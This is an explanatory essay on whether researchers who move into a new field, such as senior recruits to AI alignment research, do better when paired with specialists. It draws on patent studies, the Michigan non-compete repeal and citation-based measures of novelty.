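# Pairing researchers who change field with specialists in the new field

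## The question and how it can be studied

Established scientists sometimes move to a new field. Physicists have turned to biology, psychologists to economics and, more recently, computer scientists to the study of society. A researcher who makes such a move can start alone, with other newcomers, or with people who already know the field. People who run laboratories and funding programmes face the same choice when they decide how to support these researchers. For example, if an eminent chemist wants to start work on a laboratory's subject, its director must decide whether to ask a colleague with ten years' experience of that subject to work with her. The colleague's time is scarce, so the director should have some reason to think that the pairing will help.

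The choice has recently come up in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. The field is young, and most scientists with long records of success earned them in other fields. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a research agenda from the British government body that funds alignment projects, invites people from many disciplines to contribute. In one project the institute describes, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

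A field switcher, or switcher, is a researcher with a record in one field who starts work in another. A senior recruit is a switcher who is an established scientist and takes up alignment research. An insider is a researcher with a record in the field the switcher is entering. Pairing means that a switcher and at least one insider work together on the same project. Giving only advice or a letter of support does not count as pairing. For example, the AI Security Institute can offer the people it funds an expert researcher to discuss ideas with, which is advice unless the expert does part of the research.

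Switching is a matter of degree. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large public university and found that 38.5% were for a subject other than that of the applicant's last degree. That measure counts both a biologist who applies in cell biology and a physicist who applies in sociology as switchers. The researchers therefore also scored each application for the distance between the two subjects, with 0 for applicants who stayed in the same one.

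### Why an insider might help, and why not

The case for pairing starts from how long it takes to learn a field. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, observed that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and that the frontier differs between fields and moves over time. If knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention. They can also specialize more narrowly, which leaves them unable to develop an idea alone. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, an engineer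 named Federico Faggin.

Jones then looked for signs of this burden in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade. People who invented alone became steadily less likely to change technological area between one patent and the next. Jones measured this only for solo inventors because specialists who work in teams may change area as often as ever, presumably by relying on colleagues for the knowledge they lack.

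Jones did not compare switchers who had an insider with switchers who had none, so his results do not show that pairing works. They do suggest that an insider should matter most in areas with deeper knowledge, because teams were larger there. He measured depth by the size of the tree of earlier patents behind each new one. By this argument, an insider should be worth less in a young field, where there is less to catch up on, though how deep alignment research has become is open to dispute.

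The opposite expectation is that a specialist partner may suppress the ideas that make an outsider useful. Physicists who turned to biology brought quantitative methods that helped launch molecular biology, and psychologists who entered economics changed how economists understand decisions. Xiang and colleagues cite both as cases of outsiders enriching a field. If a newcomer is useful because she has not learned which questions specialists have agreed to drop, a partner who explains in her first week why each of her ideas is hopeless may destroy what the director recruited her for. This can happen even if he is not dogmatic. Most of her ideas probably are hopeless, and the one good idea may look to him much like the rest.

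Some pull towards the familiar is useful, though. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, recall that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them. Helping a newcomer put a strange idea in terms the field can follow is quite different from talking her out of it. But both will make her finished paper look more conventional, so it is hard to tell from the paper alone which one the specialist did.

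Some of the help an insider can give a newcomer does not require pairing. The insider knows what people in the field have already tried, including unpublished failures, and a good survey article and a few long conversations may pass on much of this. The insider can also help the newcomer choose among her ideas. If she arrives with ten and has time for two, the insider can guess which two are worth pursuing. This takes longer contact, because her ideas change as she learns, and the insider's habits can do the most harm here.

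A newcomer who needs a specialist's skills or data, rather than advice, can hardly avoid joint work unless she can hire the skill or spend years acquiring it. Hoff and Mazor needed someone to design their chip, so an afternoon's advice from Faggin would not have been enough. Another newcomer may need a delicate measurement, or records that one group has kept for thirty years.

Standing with reviewers affects how others judge a researcher's work, possibly without changing the work itself. Xiang and colleagues provide rare evidence on this. Among applicants whose recommenders had not published in the target field, a switch of average distance was associated with a chance of admission about 1.1 percentage points lower, compared with an overall admission rate of 15%. Among applicants with a recommender who had published in the field, the estimated reduction was about 0.3 points. The difference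 between the two groups was statistically significant on both alternative measures of distance but not on the main one, so it is only suggestive. It may also reflect preparation rather than reputation, because applicants who can get such a letter have often already worked or studied in the field.

The distinction matters to the director in practice. If the chemist lacks only standing, a letter is enough, and half a year of a colleague's time would be a poor way to provide it.

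### The yardsticks

Researchers can't read and judge a million papers individually, so most research on these questions relies on counts, usually of citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper. Raw counts are misleading when people change field, because fields differ in how much they cite and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Normalising corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. Suppose a scientist's papers received 12 citations each in a field where the average is 10. She then moves to a field where the average is 30, and her new papers receive 24 each. Her raw count has doubled, but her normalised score has fallen from 1.2 to 0.8.

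*Become a better you* (2021) compares the average citations of scientists' earlier and later papers, and reports a larger gain for those who changed direction more. The scientist in the example would show a 100% gain by this measure. The paper raises the possibility that people move into "hot" fields where every paper collects more citations, and it reports a strong positive correlation in all the cases it examines. Other research finds the reverse, a "pivot penalty" in which the impact of scientists' work declines as they move further from their past focus.

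Normalising requires someone to decide which field a paper belongs to, which is difficult because a switcher's papers often lie between two. Those 24 citations are 0.8 of the average in her new field and 2.4 times the average in her old one. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer objected to the use of journals in place of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. If unfamiliar work takes longer to find readers, a count that stops after a few years will undervalue it. Pairing can also raise a newcomer's citation count even when the specialist hasn't improved the paper, because the specialist's friends and former students cite his work.

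Averages also hide rare successes, which may be the whole reason to recruit an eminent outsider, so studies also count hit papers, usually the 5% most cited of their field and year. Uzzi and colleagues instead took the top 5% of their entire data set, counting citations through eight years after publication. This favours fields that cite heavily unless the analysis later adjusts for field. Hits are also rare, which makes small groups hard to judge. If twenty senior recruits write three papers each and are no better than anyone else, they should produce three hits on average. Six would look like a doubled rate, but chance alone produces six or more about one time in thirteen.

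A paper is novel if it combines sources that other authors have rarely or never combined, and conventional if its combinations are already common, however the paper is received. To measure this, Uzzi and colleagues took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often the pair appeared across all papers published that year with how often it would appear if the citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* far less often. Since a paper has many such pairs, it can be conventional in most of them and novel in a few.

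The measure is ingenious but rather indirect, because it uses journals as a proxy for ideas. A newcomer who thinks about an old problem in a new way but cites the usual journals will score as conventional. Combining disciplines does not guarantee novelty, since only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than chance in the 1990s. A combination may also be rare because it is a bad idea.

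Grant success is the share of applications that reviewers choose to fund. A major advantage of this measure is that it includes failures. A researcher who changes field and gives up after two years leaves no paper to count, but her rejected application is still on file. However, grant success reflects what reviewers expected before the work began. Adding a respected specialist may raise an application's chances through his reputation alone, in which case the success rate would rise even though the research had not benefited.

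None of these measures directly shows whether a finding is true or useful. A heavily cited paper may be wrong, and a heavily cited alignment paper may do nothing to make any AI system safer.

### Selection, and what comparing people with themselves can do about it

Even with a perfect outcome measure, a study needs the right comparison group. A researcher who changes field and works with a specialist may do better than one who works alone because two people can do more than one. To measure what the specialist's knowledge of the field adds, a study should compare the pair with two newcomers working together.

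The larger problem is selection. People who choose to switch, or to pair, may differ beforehand from those who do not. Among doctoral applicants, those who stayed in their subject had an average undergraduate grade of 3.61 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.53 for those who moved furthest. If the movers later do worse, some of the shortfall may predate the move. Xiang and colleagues could adjust for this, because universities record grades. Compared with others applying to the same programme in the same year, the average switcher's chance of admission was 1.05 percentage points lower, and 0.80 points lower once they took account of grades, test scores, research experience and other background. The second figure comes from fewer than half as many applications, those with complete records, so the adjustment may not account for all of the change. No one can adjust for determination or the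 quality of an applicant's idea, because nobody records them. Among senior recruits, selection may well run in the other direction, since the most secure and successful scientists are best placed to start again.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 scientists change field, 100 with an insider and 100 alone, and insiders have no effect on whether a paper is a hit. Strong researchers write a hit paper 12% of the time and the others 4% of the time. Insiders prefer to work with strong researchers, so 70 of the 100 who pair are strong, compared with 30 of the 100 who work alone. The papers from pairs will then be hits 9.6% of the time and the solo papers 6.4% of the time. Pairing appears to raise the chance of a hit by half, but the difference comes entirely from there being more strong researchers in the paired group.

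The standard defence is to compare each researcher with herself over time, checking whether her papers in the new field do better with an insider among the authors than without one. Statisticians call this including fixed effects for individuals. Each person gets her own baseline, so anything constant about her, such as talent, schooling or a famous name, drops out of the comparison. In the example, this removes all of the false advantage, because strong researchers are compared only with themselves.

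Comparing papers by the same researcher does not remove what varies within her career. Suppose one of the strong researchers writes twenty papers, ten with an insider and ten alone. Half of her ideas are promising and become hits 20% of the time; the other half are ordinary and become hits 4% of the time, which gives her the same 12% overall. Insiders are busy and agree to join when an idea looks good, so eight of the ten joint papers start from promising ideas, but only two of the ten solo papers do. Her joint papers will be hits 16.8% of the time and her solo papers 7.2%. The comparison therefore shows the chance of a hit more than doubling with an insider, even though the insider contributes nothing.

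The error can as easily go the other way. If a newcomer calls in an insider only when she is stuck, her joint papers will be the ones that began worst, and pairing will look useless or harmful even though it may have rescued several of them. Timing causes a similar problem, because people may change field when their old line of work is producing less, or just after a success that gave them the freedom to move. In either case, their earlier papers don't show what they would have done had they stayed. Better records of each project help a little, but removing the problem requires something other than anyone's judgement to determine who works with whom, such as a lottery or an insider moving away for family reasons.

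## American inventors who patented in a new field

*Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?* (Arts and Fleming, 2018) makes the most direct comparison of switchers who had an insider with switchers who had none. It follows 396,336 inventors through the American patents that their employers applied for and received between 1975 and 2002. Each of the roughly 2.7 million entries in the data is one inventor on one patent, so a patent with three inventors appears three times. That patent may be one inventor's first in the field and routine work for the other two.

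Arts and Fleming compared each inventor's work only with that inventor's other work at the same firm, which also removes any steady advantage of working for a company with good laboratories. They adjusted for whether the inventor had a team, how many earlier patents the team had and how specialized it was. These adjustments partly separate the benefit of an expert's knowledge from the benefit of having any colleague. Failed projects are still missing from the data because they left no patent.

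The patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. An inventor is "exploring new fields" when he patents in a class where he has no earlier patent. He has an "expert team" if at least one co-inventor already has a patent in that class. A single patent is a weak test of expertise. A chemist who filed her first battery patent last spring counts as a battery expert this year, while an engineer who has worked on batteries for ten years without patenting counts as a newcomer. Such errors usually make teams with and without an expert look more alike than they are, so a real specialist may help more than the results suggest. But the label may also reflect resources as well as knowledge, because a co-inventor with a patent in the class probably works in a part of the firm that already has equipment and customers for that kind of product.

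Arts and Fleming measured a patent's value by the citations it received from later patents, and its novelty by the number of pairs of technology subclasses it was the first to combine. Uzzi and colleagues similarly counted unusual pairs of journals in their work on papers.

Inventors who entered a new class without an expert received 3.0% fewer citations than they did in familiar classes. This loss is small, but it is in the same direction as the "pivot penalty" for scientific papers. With an expert on the team, the effect of switching was 8.3% more favourable. Together, these figures imply that inventors who worked with an expert received about 5% more citations in a new class than in a familiar one (0.970 × 1.083 ≈ 1.05), whereas Arts and Fleming describe the loss as "muted".

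### Four inventors

That calculation compares switching with staying. The director in the earlier example needs to compare a switcher who has an expert with one who doesn't, which also requires knowing how much an expert helps people who stay in their field. Arts and Fleming give all the necessary coefficients in a version of the analysis that uses the share of a patent's classes that are new to the inventor. Suppose four otherwise similar inventors each file a patent. Two work entirely in familiar classes and two entirely in new ones, and one inventor in each pair has an expert.

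The analysis uses logarithms, so the coefficients can be added, and raising *e* to the total gives the ratio of an inventor's result to that of the first inventor, who stays in his field without an expert. For citations, the coefficient is −0.0285 for switching and +0.0350 for having an expert, with a further +0.0707 for doing both. The total for the inventor who switches with an expert is −0.0285 + 0.0350 + 0.0707 = 0.0772, or about 8.0% more citations. For new combinations, the coefficients in the same order are +0.0623, −0.0430 and +0.0269, and his total is 0.0462, or about 4.7% more.

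| Inventor | Citations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, no expert | baseline | baseline |
| Switches, no expert | −2.8% | +6.4% |
| Stays, with an expert | +3.6% | −4.2% |
| Switches, with an expert | +8.0% | +4.7% |

Working with an expert helps inventors who switch fields much more than those who stay. Switchers with an expert receive about 11% more citations than switchers without one, while the gain for those who stay is under 4%. The switchers' gain is still modest in absolute terms. If a patent by an inventor who stays receives ten citations, one by a switcher without an expert receives roughly 9.7, and one by a switcher with an expert receives roughly 10.8.

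The novelty column gives some support to the worry that specialists make newcomers more conventional. A switcher with an expert produces about 1.6% fewer new combinations than a switcher alone. When Arts and Fleming counted new combinations of cited patents instead, the shortfall was 1.4%. This drop is small next to the 11% gain in citations, and it may not be a loss. Experts also lower the count when they steer a switcher away from a combination that somebody tried years ago and found useless, as a good colleague should.

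Arts and Fleming also estimated the odds that a patent would be among the 5% most cited of its class and year. If an inventor who stays in the same field without an expert has a 5% chance of such a hit, their estimates imply a chance of 5.1% for someone who switches alone, 5.7% for someone who stays with an expert and 6.6% for someone who switches with one. So switching alone lowers the average slightly but doesn't make a hit less likely. Experts do help, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. Twenty recruits new to the field who each file three patents would produce about 3.9 hits with experts and 3.1 without, a difference too small for any laboratory to detect from its own records.

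In the same analysis, working in a team raised the odds of a hit by about a third, regardless of the members' expertise. Adding an expert in the new field raised a switcher's odds by a further 29%. Much of the expert's apparent benefit in a simple comparison of pairs with lone inventors may therefore come from having any teammate at all.

Patent renewals offer a partial check on whether an expert's acquaintances are inflating the citations, because owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force and are unlikely to pay for an invention they consider worthless. Switching fields without an expert reduced renewals by about 0.9%, and having an expert made up roughly three-quarters of that loss. For citations, having an expert more than made up the whole loss. The percentages are not directly comparable, because an owner can renew a patent only a few times and renewals therefore vary much less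 than citations. Still, only the citation results show experts reversing the loss from switching, so it is safer to conclude that experts reduce it.

A harder problem is that comparing an inventor with himself holds the newcomer constant, but the expert still changes from project to project. For example, a company's best battery engineer might already be developing a promising cell and ask a colleague from the plastics department to help with the casing. If the resulting patent does well, the colleague has a successful patent in a new class with an expert on the team, but it might have done just as well with a different plastics engineer or an outside supplier. The patent lists both names but doesn't show whose project it was. Adjusting for the team's earlier patents removes some of this bias, because productive engineers have more of them, but a patent count is a poor measure of the quality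 of one idea.

Arts and Fleming's results could arise because newcomers do well when they join an insider's project or because insiders improve a newcomer's project. The difference matters for senior recruits, who would normally be expected to bring their own research programme.

These inventors are also not obviously comparable in standing to senior recruits. Those with at least 13 earlier patents come closest, but that many patents may reflect steady work in a large industrial laboratory more than eminence. In the analysis of the most cited patents, the odds of a hit were about a fifth lower when an inventor's count of earlier patents had doubled, compared with the same person's other patents at the same firm. Age may be part of the reason, or companies may keep inventors who had an early success and never repeat it. Either way, a long patent record is a doubtful basis for predicting the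 success of an inventor's next patent, whether or not the inventor changes field.

### Published science as a substitute

A newcomer can learn some of what an insider knows by reading. Arts and Fleming found that the loss from entering a new patent class was also smaller when the inventor drew on the field's scientific literature. They estimated this effect alongside the effect of working with experts.

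An inventor who works entirely in patent classes new to him, with neither an expert nor published science to draw on, receives 3.6% fewer citations than one who stays in familiar classes and also has neither. Compared with that same inventor in familiar classes, the switcher receives 6.9% more citations with an expert alone, 7.3% more with published science alone, and about 19% more with both. The last figure is less certain than the others because the model assumes that the effects of the two kinds of help add up. For citations, published science seems to help a newcomer about as much as an expert does.

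Inventors who changed field produced the most novel work when they used the literature. They made 8.6% more new combinations than inventors who stayed in their field, compared with 5.9% more for those who switched without help and 4.2% more for those who worked with an expert. This may be because readers are free to apply a paper's findings in unintended ways, whereas an expert colleague might object.

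For the director and her chemist, a reading list would be far cheaper than half a year of a colleague's time. But patents that drew on science also received about 6% more citations when the inventor stayed in familiar classes, so part of the advantage probably comes from the kind of invention that has a scientific literature behind it. A company that gives its inventors time to read papers may also support them in other ways. And reading can replace a colleague's help only where people have written down what they know. An inventor can look up the properties of an alloy, but he will have more trouble finding out which furnace settings other teams tried and abandoned.

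### The Michigan law

Comparing inventors with themselves does not account for the timing of a switch, which may follow an unproductive period or a success. Arts and Fleming therefore studied inventors in Michigan who switched because of something outside their control.

Many employment contracts contain a non-compete clause, which bars an employee who leaves from working for a competitor, usually for one or two years. A 1905 Michigan statute had made such clauses void. In March 1985 the state legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed a number of old statutes, including this one, and the clauses became enforceable.

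Michigan seems to have lifted its ban on non-compete clauses unintentionally. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) found no mention of non-competes as a motive in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. They also interviewed two Michigan lawyers who had written about the change in 1985. One called it "really out of the blue". The other, Louis Rabaut, said lawyers had not been thinking about non-competes at all until they noticed the prohibition was gone. Two years later the legislature added a rule that the clauses must be reasonable in length and scope, as most states require, but did not restore the ban.

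The repeal gave inventors who changed jobs a reason to change field as well. A non-compete typically bars an employee from joining named competitors but lets him practise his trade elsewhere. As Marx and his co-authors point out, a programmer with widely useful skills can easily find an employer in an unrelated industry. A speech recognition scientist is worse off, because the companies that most want her are her employer's rivals. If she leaves, she may have to work on something else.

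Arts and Fleming therefore concentrated on inventors who moved between firms in Michigan after the repeal. They compared these inventors with inventors in ten states where non-competes remained unenforceable throughout, including California, Connecticut and Minnesota. The comparison has to remove any differences between job changers and other inventors that exist in every state, and any differences between Michigan and the other states that are unrelated to contracts.

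As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after the repeal, the share of inventors entering a new field rises from 50% to 60% among Michigan job changers and from 30% to 32% among Michigan inventors who stay with their employer. In the other states, it rises from 50% to 53% among job changers and from 30% to 32% among stayers. The increase is therefore eight percentage points larger for job changers than for stayers in Michigan, and one point larger elsewhere. The repeal caused the other seven points of the increase among Michigan job changers.

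Suppose the same subtraction for citations shows that Michigan's job changers fell behind by 3.5%. If the law affected their citations only by making some of them switch fields, the whole shortfall comes from those seven in every hundred, who must have lost about half their citations (3.5 divided by 7).

Arts and Fleming estimated that switching fields reduced citations by 41% to 59%, depending on the specification, compared with 3.0% in the main analysis. Having an expert in the new field made up for only part of the loss.

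The large gap between 3% and 50% has at least two possible explanations. Inventors who switch freely choose when to move and which field to enter. If they move only when they have a good idea, their results understate how much switching would hurt other inventors, and the Michigan figure is closer to the truth. Alternatively, the Michigan figure may be accurate only for people like those the law pushed, who did not want to change field and had little say in where they landed. Separate research on the same repeal gives some support to the second explanation. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after 1985 than similar workers in other states, and that those who switched earned less.

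Senior recruits are volunteers, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how well they will do. But a scientist who would have stayed in her field without a funder's money and flattery is closer to the Michigan case.

### How far the Michigan estimate can be trusted

The method also magnifies small errors, because it divides one small number by another. If one percentage point of the 3.5% shortfall in the invented example had another cause, the estimated loss per switch would drop from 50% to 36%. So it matters a good deal whether the law changed anything else about the people who moved.

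After Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found, job moves by its inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. They fell by another 12.4% for each standard deviation of specialization. Those who still moved were therefore a selected group. Arts and Fleming found no significant difference between them and other job changers in their earlier record, including their patents, citations and number of collaborators. This is only partly reassuring, because their best estimate was that Michigan's later job changers had about 10% fewer citations to their earlier patents, with a margin of error from roughly 24% fewer to 8% more. A 10% difference in ability would be far larger than the 3.5% shortfall in the example.

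Some inventors avoided the choice by leaving the state. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes an engineer in New York who wanted to join a rival internet-search company. When his old employer threatened to sue, the rival gave him a job in California instead, where courts do not enforce non-competes. In Michigan, the share of patents that showed an inventor moving to a state that does not enforce them rose from 0.24% before the repeal to 0.32% after it, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. The increase was concentrated among inventors with more than the median number of collaborators, for whom the Michigan figure rose from 0.21% to 0.51%. For the rest, it fell slightly. Inventors whose work received more citations also left disproportionately. These flows are small and could hardly halve anyone's citations directly, but they removed some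 of the people best placed to find a partner in a new field.

The law may also have made research in Michigan worse in ways unrelated to changing field. Across all patents, Michigan inventors produced about 3.5% more new combinations after the repeal and received 4.0% fewer citations, relative to the comparison states. These changes are in the same direction as those for inventors who switched field, but smaller. Switching probably doesn't explain the whole drop in citations. Even if every switch halved a patent's citations, the law would have had to cause a switch in about 8% of all Michigan patents to lower the average by that much. First patents with a new employer made up only about 8% of the total in Arts and Fleming's sample of experienced inventors, and many of those inventors would have switched anyway. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*,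 Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) used changes in the law of several states and found that stricter enforcement led to fewer patents, which they interpret as a real loss of innovation. Comparing job changers with inventors who stayed removes any harm that affected both groups equally, but not harm that fell mainly on job changers, such as having to accept a worse employer in the same field.

Critics also dispute whether Michigan's 1985 repeal of its ban on non-competes applied to contracts people had already signed. An opinion article in The Hill argues that a leading study of Michigan wrongly assumed it did. Marx, Singh and Fleming maintain that it did, since the legislature removed the ban without limiting the change to new contracts. They add that companies often include non-competes even where courts will not enforce them, as 58% of a sample of large Californian firms did. Barnett and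 Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*, conclude more broadly that the best-known studies do not establish that non-competes reduce either mobility or innovation. If the repeal applied only to new contracts, its effect would have built up gradually. A comparison that runs to 1995 could still detect it, but the push towards new fields would have been weak at first, which would make the division less reliable.

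Even if all these doubts were settled in Arts and Fleming's favour, the experiment would measure the effect of switching fields, not of pairing with a specialist. The repeal gave inventors a reason to leave their field but no reason to work with an expert in the next one, except that a person who joins a firm in an unfamiliar industry is likely to meet people who know it. Suppose the law pushes two engine designers into medical devices. One joins an established manufacturer and shares her first patent there with a colleague who has five in the class. The other joins a company that is new to the business and has no such colleague. If the first designer's patent receives more citations, the colleague may be the reason, but the manufacturer may also have better laboratories, or it may have chosen among applicants and hired the better designer.

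Separating these would require a second accident that determined which switchers had an expert. Without such an accident, the Michigan estimate for experts depends on the same assumption as the main analysis, that switchers who had an expert would otherwise have done about as well as those who didn't.

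## Papers that combine familiar and unfamiliar sources

The best-known research on how scientific papers combine ideas, by Uzzi and colleagues, found that the papers most likely to become hits draw mainly on very familiar combinations of sources and add a few unusual ones. One might hope to get this mixture by pairing a specialist, who would supply the familiar part, with a researcher new to the field, who would supply the unusual part, but a lone author can produce it too. Patent records show which inventors were new to a technology class and which of their colleagues already had a patent in it. The research on papers doesn't separate newcomers from specialists in this way, because it studied what papers cite rather than who wrote them.

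### From a reference list to two scores

Uzzi and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers and 15,613 journals. The journals can form more than 122 million pairs. The researchers shuffled the citations to randomize which papers each paper cited, but kept each paper's number of references, its number of later citations, and the spread of citations over time. Famous journals therefore appear in many pairs in the shuffled data too. Otherwise, any two famous journals would look like a popular combination simply because authors cite both so often.

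Repeated shuffling gives each pair an average count and a standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies between shuffles. The pair's z-score is its actual count minus the shuffled average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two journals appear together 40 times, compared with an average of 100 times in the shuffles and a standard deviation of 5. The z-score is (40 − 100) / 5 = −12. Pairs with negative scores are rarer than expected by chance, and those with positive scores are more common.

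For example, a hypothetical paper on hearing cites five articles, four from different hearing journals and one from a bridge engineering journal. The five journals make ten pairs. The six pairs of hearing journals might score 70, 90, 100, 110, 130 and 150, and the four pairs that include the engineering journal might score −3, −5, −8 and −12. The median score, which measures conventionality, is 80. The 10th percentile, which measures novelty, is about −12, because with only ten pairs it is roughly the lowest score.

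A paper counts as highly conventional if its median is in the upper half of all papers, and as highly novel if its 10th percentile is below zero. The halfway mark in the 1980s was 69.0, so a paper from that decade with this reference list would be both. If an article from a second engineering journal replaced one of the hearing articles, six of the ten pairs would cross between the two fields. If all six were rarer than expected by chance, the median would fall below zero and the paper would no longer count as highly conventional.

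Few real papers go that far. In the 1990s only 2.67% had a median below zero, while 40.7% had a 10th percentile below zero.

Z-scores grow with the volume of publication. If four times as many people publish in a field and their citing habits stay the same, a pair's excess over chance roughly quadruples but its standard deviation doubles, so its z-score doubles. Papers in large fields can therefore look more conventional than papers in small ones even when their authors are equally adventurous.

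### Which papers become hits

The two scores divide papers published between 1990 and 2000 into four types. By definition, 5% of all these papers are hits.

| Type of paper | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Highly conventional and highly novel | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional only | 5.82 |
| Highly novel only | 5.33 |
| Neither | 2.05 |

There is no sign in these figures that familiar and unfamiliar sources make each other more valuable. Compared with papers that are neither conventional nor novel, papers that are only conventional have 3.77 more hits per 100 and papers that are only novel have 3.28 more. Papers that are both have 7.06 more, almost exactly the sum of the two (7.05). So novelty goes with about the same number of extra hits whether or not the rest of the paper is conventional. This gives a director no reason to expect an insider's familiarity with the field to multiply the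 value of a switcher's unusual ideas, though both seem worth having.

Mixed papers are also rare, at 6.7% of all papers, so they account for only about one in eight hits (0.067 × 9.11 ≈ 0.61 of every 5 hits). More than nine in ten of them are not hits.

Uzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in other decades from 1950 onwards, with hits defined as the top 1% or 10%, and when they examined 243 fields separately. Differences in field size are therefore unlikely to explain the result. After they adjusted for field, the chance of a hit was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. The most successful papers were thus much more conventional than the typical paper, even when they also contained something unusual.

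None of this shows that an author can improve a paper by citing more familiar sources. Scientists who know a field well probably both cite its standard works and choose better problems. Authors can also add standard references after they finish the research, sometimes because a reviewer asked for them. These additions would raise the paper's conventionality without changing its findings.

### Novelty or just distance between fields

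A more basic objection is that the novelty score may not measure novelty. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) examined 230,854 articles from American Physical Society journals. They replaced journals with the subject codes that physicists assign to their papers, because one journal can cover many specialities. A citation to *Science*, for instance, may be to an article on economics or almost any other subject.

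Their version of the novelty score had a correlation of 0.91 with the average distance between the fields a paper cites, and 0.89 with a broader index of interdisciplinarity. The measures also had similar relationships with citations. The correlations between the measures were also very high in shuffled data, which suggests that they come from the way the scores are built. If so, Uzzi's results may mean that papers do well when they add something from a distant field to a familiar base, whether or not the idea is new.

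An author can also do something new with entirely familiar materials. Fontana and colleagues compare this to butane and isobutane, which can't be distinguished by listing their atoms. Both consist of four carbon and ten hydrogen atoms, but the atoms are arranged differently, which gives the two compounds different properties. For example, the method of cooling and trapping atoms with laser light, which won the 1997 Nobel Prize in physics, drew on a narrow range of fields.

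A test of the score against expert opinion used 61 articles connected with Nobel Prizes or included in the society's lists of milestones. Their average novelty score was 0.62, the same as for all articles. Sixteen were in the top fifth for novelty, compared with about twelve expected by chance. None was in the top 1%, but fewer than one would be expected there by chance. A set this small could easily fail to show a modest tendency for landmark papers to score higher. The results do rule out the idea that a high score reliably indicates a breakthrough in physics.

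The objection can be partly answered. The novelty score differs sharply between real and shuffled citations, so it does reflect something about how scientists choose their sources. Its overlap with interdisciplinarity also matters less when studying field switchers than when studying creativity in general, because switchers mainly bring material from another field.

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) measure separately how surprising a paper's content and its sources are. They built a model that predicts next year's combinations of keywords and of cited journals from those of earlier years. They then gave each paper one score for how improbable its combination of keywords was (its content) and another for its combination of cited journals (its "context"). The two scores were practically unrelated among biomedical papers.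 Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine had unusual content but cited less surprising combinations of journals than the average paper, which fits what Fontana and colleagues found in physics.

On Faculty Opinions, a website where scientists recommend biomedical papers, experts tended to label papers with surprising content as new findings. They more often labelled papers with surprising context, meaning surprising combinations of journals, as controversial, as interesting hypotheses or as technical advances. One example is a paper by Altschul and others on a program for searching protein and DNA databases. It ranked in the 97th percentile for context but only the 15th for content, because it brought computing methods to biology without reporting a surprising biological discovery. It became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time. An outsider who brings such a tool can be extremely useful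 without having any new idea about the field itself.

Shi and Evans count the 10% most cited papers of a year as hits. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely. The chance of a hit rose steadily with surprise. This can be true even though Uzzi's most successful papers were highly conventional, because one strange journal can make a whole reference list improbable while leaving its median almost unchanged, as in the article on bridges.

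### Who supplies the two parts

Uzzi and colleagues offer evidence on one aspect of authorship, the number of authors. They found high novelty in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two and 49.7% of papers by three or more. In their summary, they report that teams are 37.7% more likely than lone authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material. That figure comes from the ratio of 49.7 to 36.1, so it counts all highly novel papers, including those that are not conventional. Conventionality did not differ significantly with the number of authors.

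These results fit a division of labour in which one member knows the field and another brings something unusual. They give less support to the simplest pairing, of one switcher and one insider, because two authors were only 3.7 percentage points more likely than one to write a highly novel paper. Larger teams also produced more hits than smaller ones at almost every mixture of novelty and conventionality. Some of their advantage therefore comes from something other than the mixture of sources, perhaps labour, equipment or more people to publicize the result.

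The mixture also doesn't show who was on the team. The invented paper on hearing could be by a bridge engineer and a hearing specialist, by a hearing specialist who happened to read an article about bridges, or by an engineer who spent a year reading about hearing. The reverse list, with four articles on bridges and one on hearing, would score much the same, because a combination counts as familiar if it is common anywhere in science. A researcher who changes field can therefore supply the familiar part from her old field. Readers in her new field may find such a paper quite strange despite its high conventionality score.

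Papers by scientists who move far from their earlier work tend to be less conventional, so they may lack something that a specialist in the new field could supply. Reference lists alone cannot show whether specialists supply it.

Shi and Evans come closer to an answer because they used authors' earlier publications. They compared three ways a paper's authorship can be surprising. An author may have worked in an unusual mixture of fields, a team may bring together an unusual combination of fields, or the authors may publish in a journal far from the fields they have published in before, which Shi and Evans call an expedition. Hits became gradually more common as careers and teams became more unusual, and much more common with distant expeditions. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and expeditions remained associated with hits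 even when neither the authors' careers nor the team was unusual.

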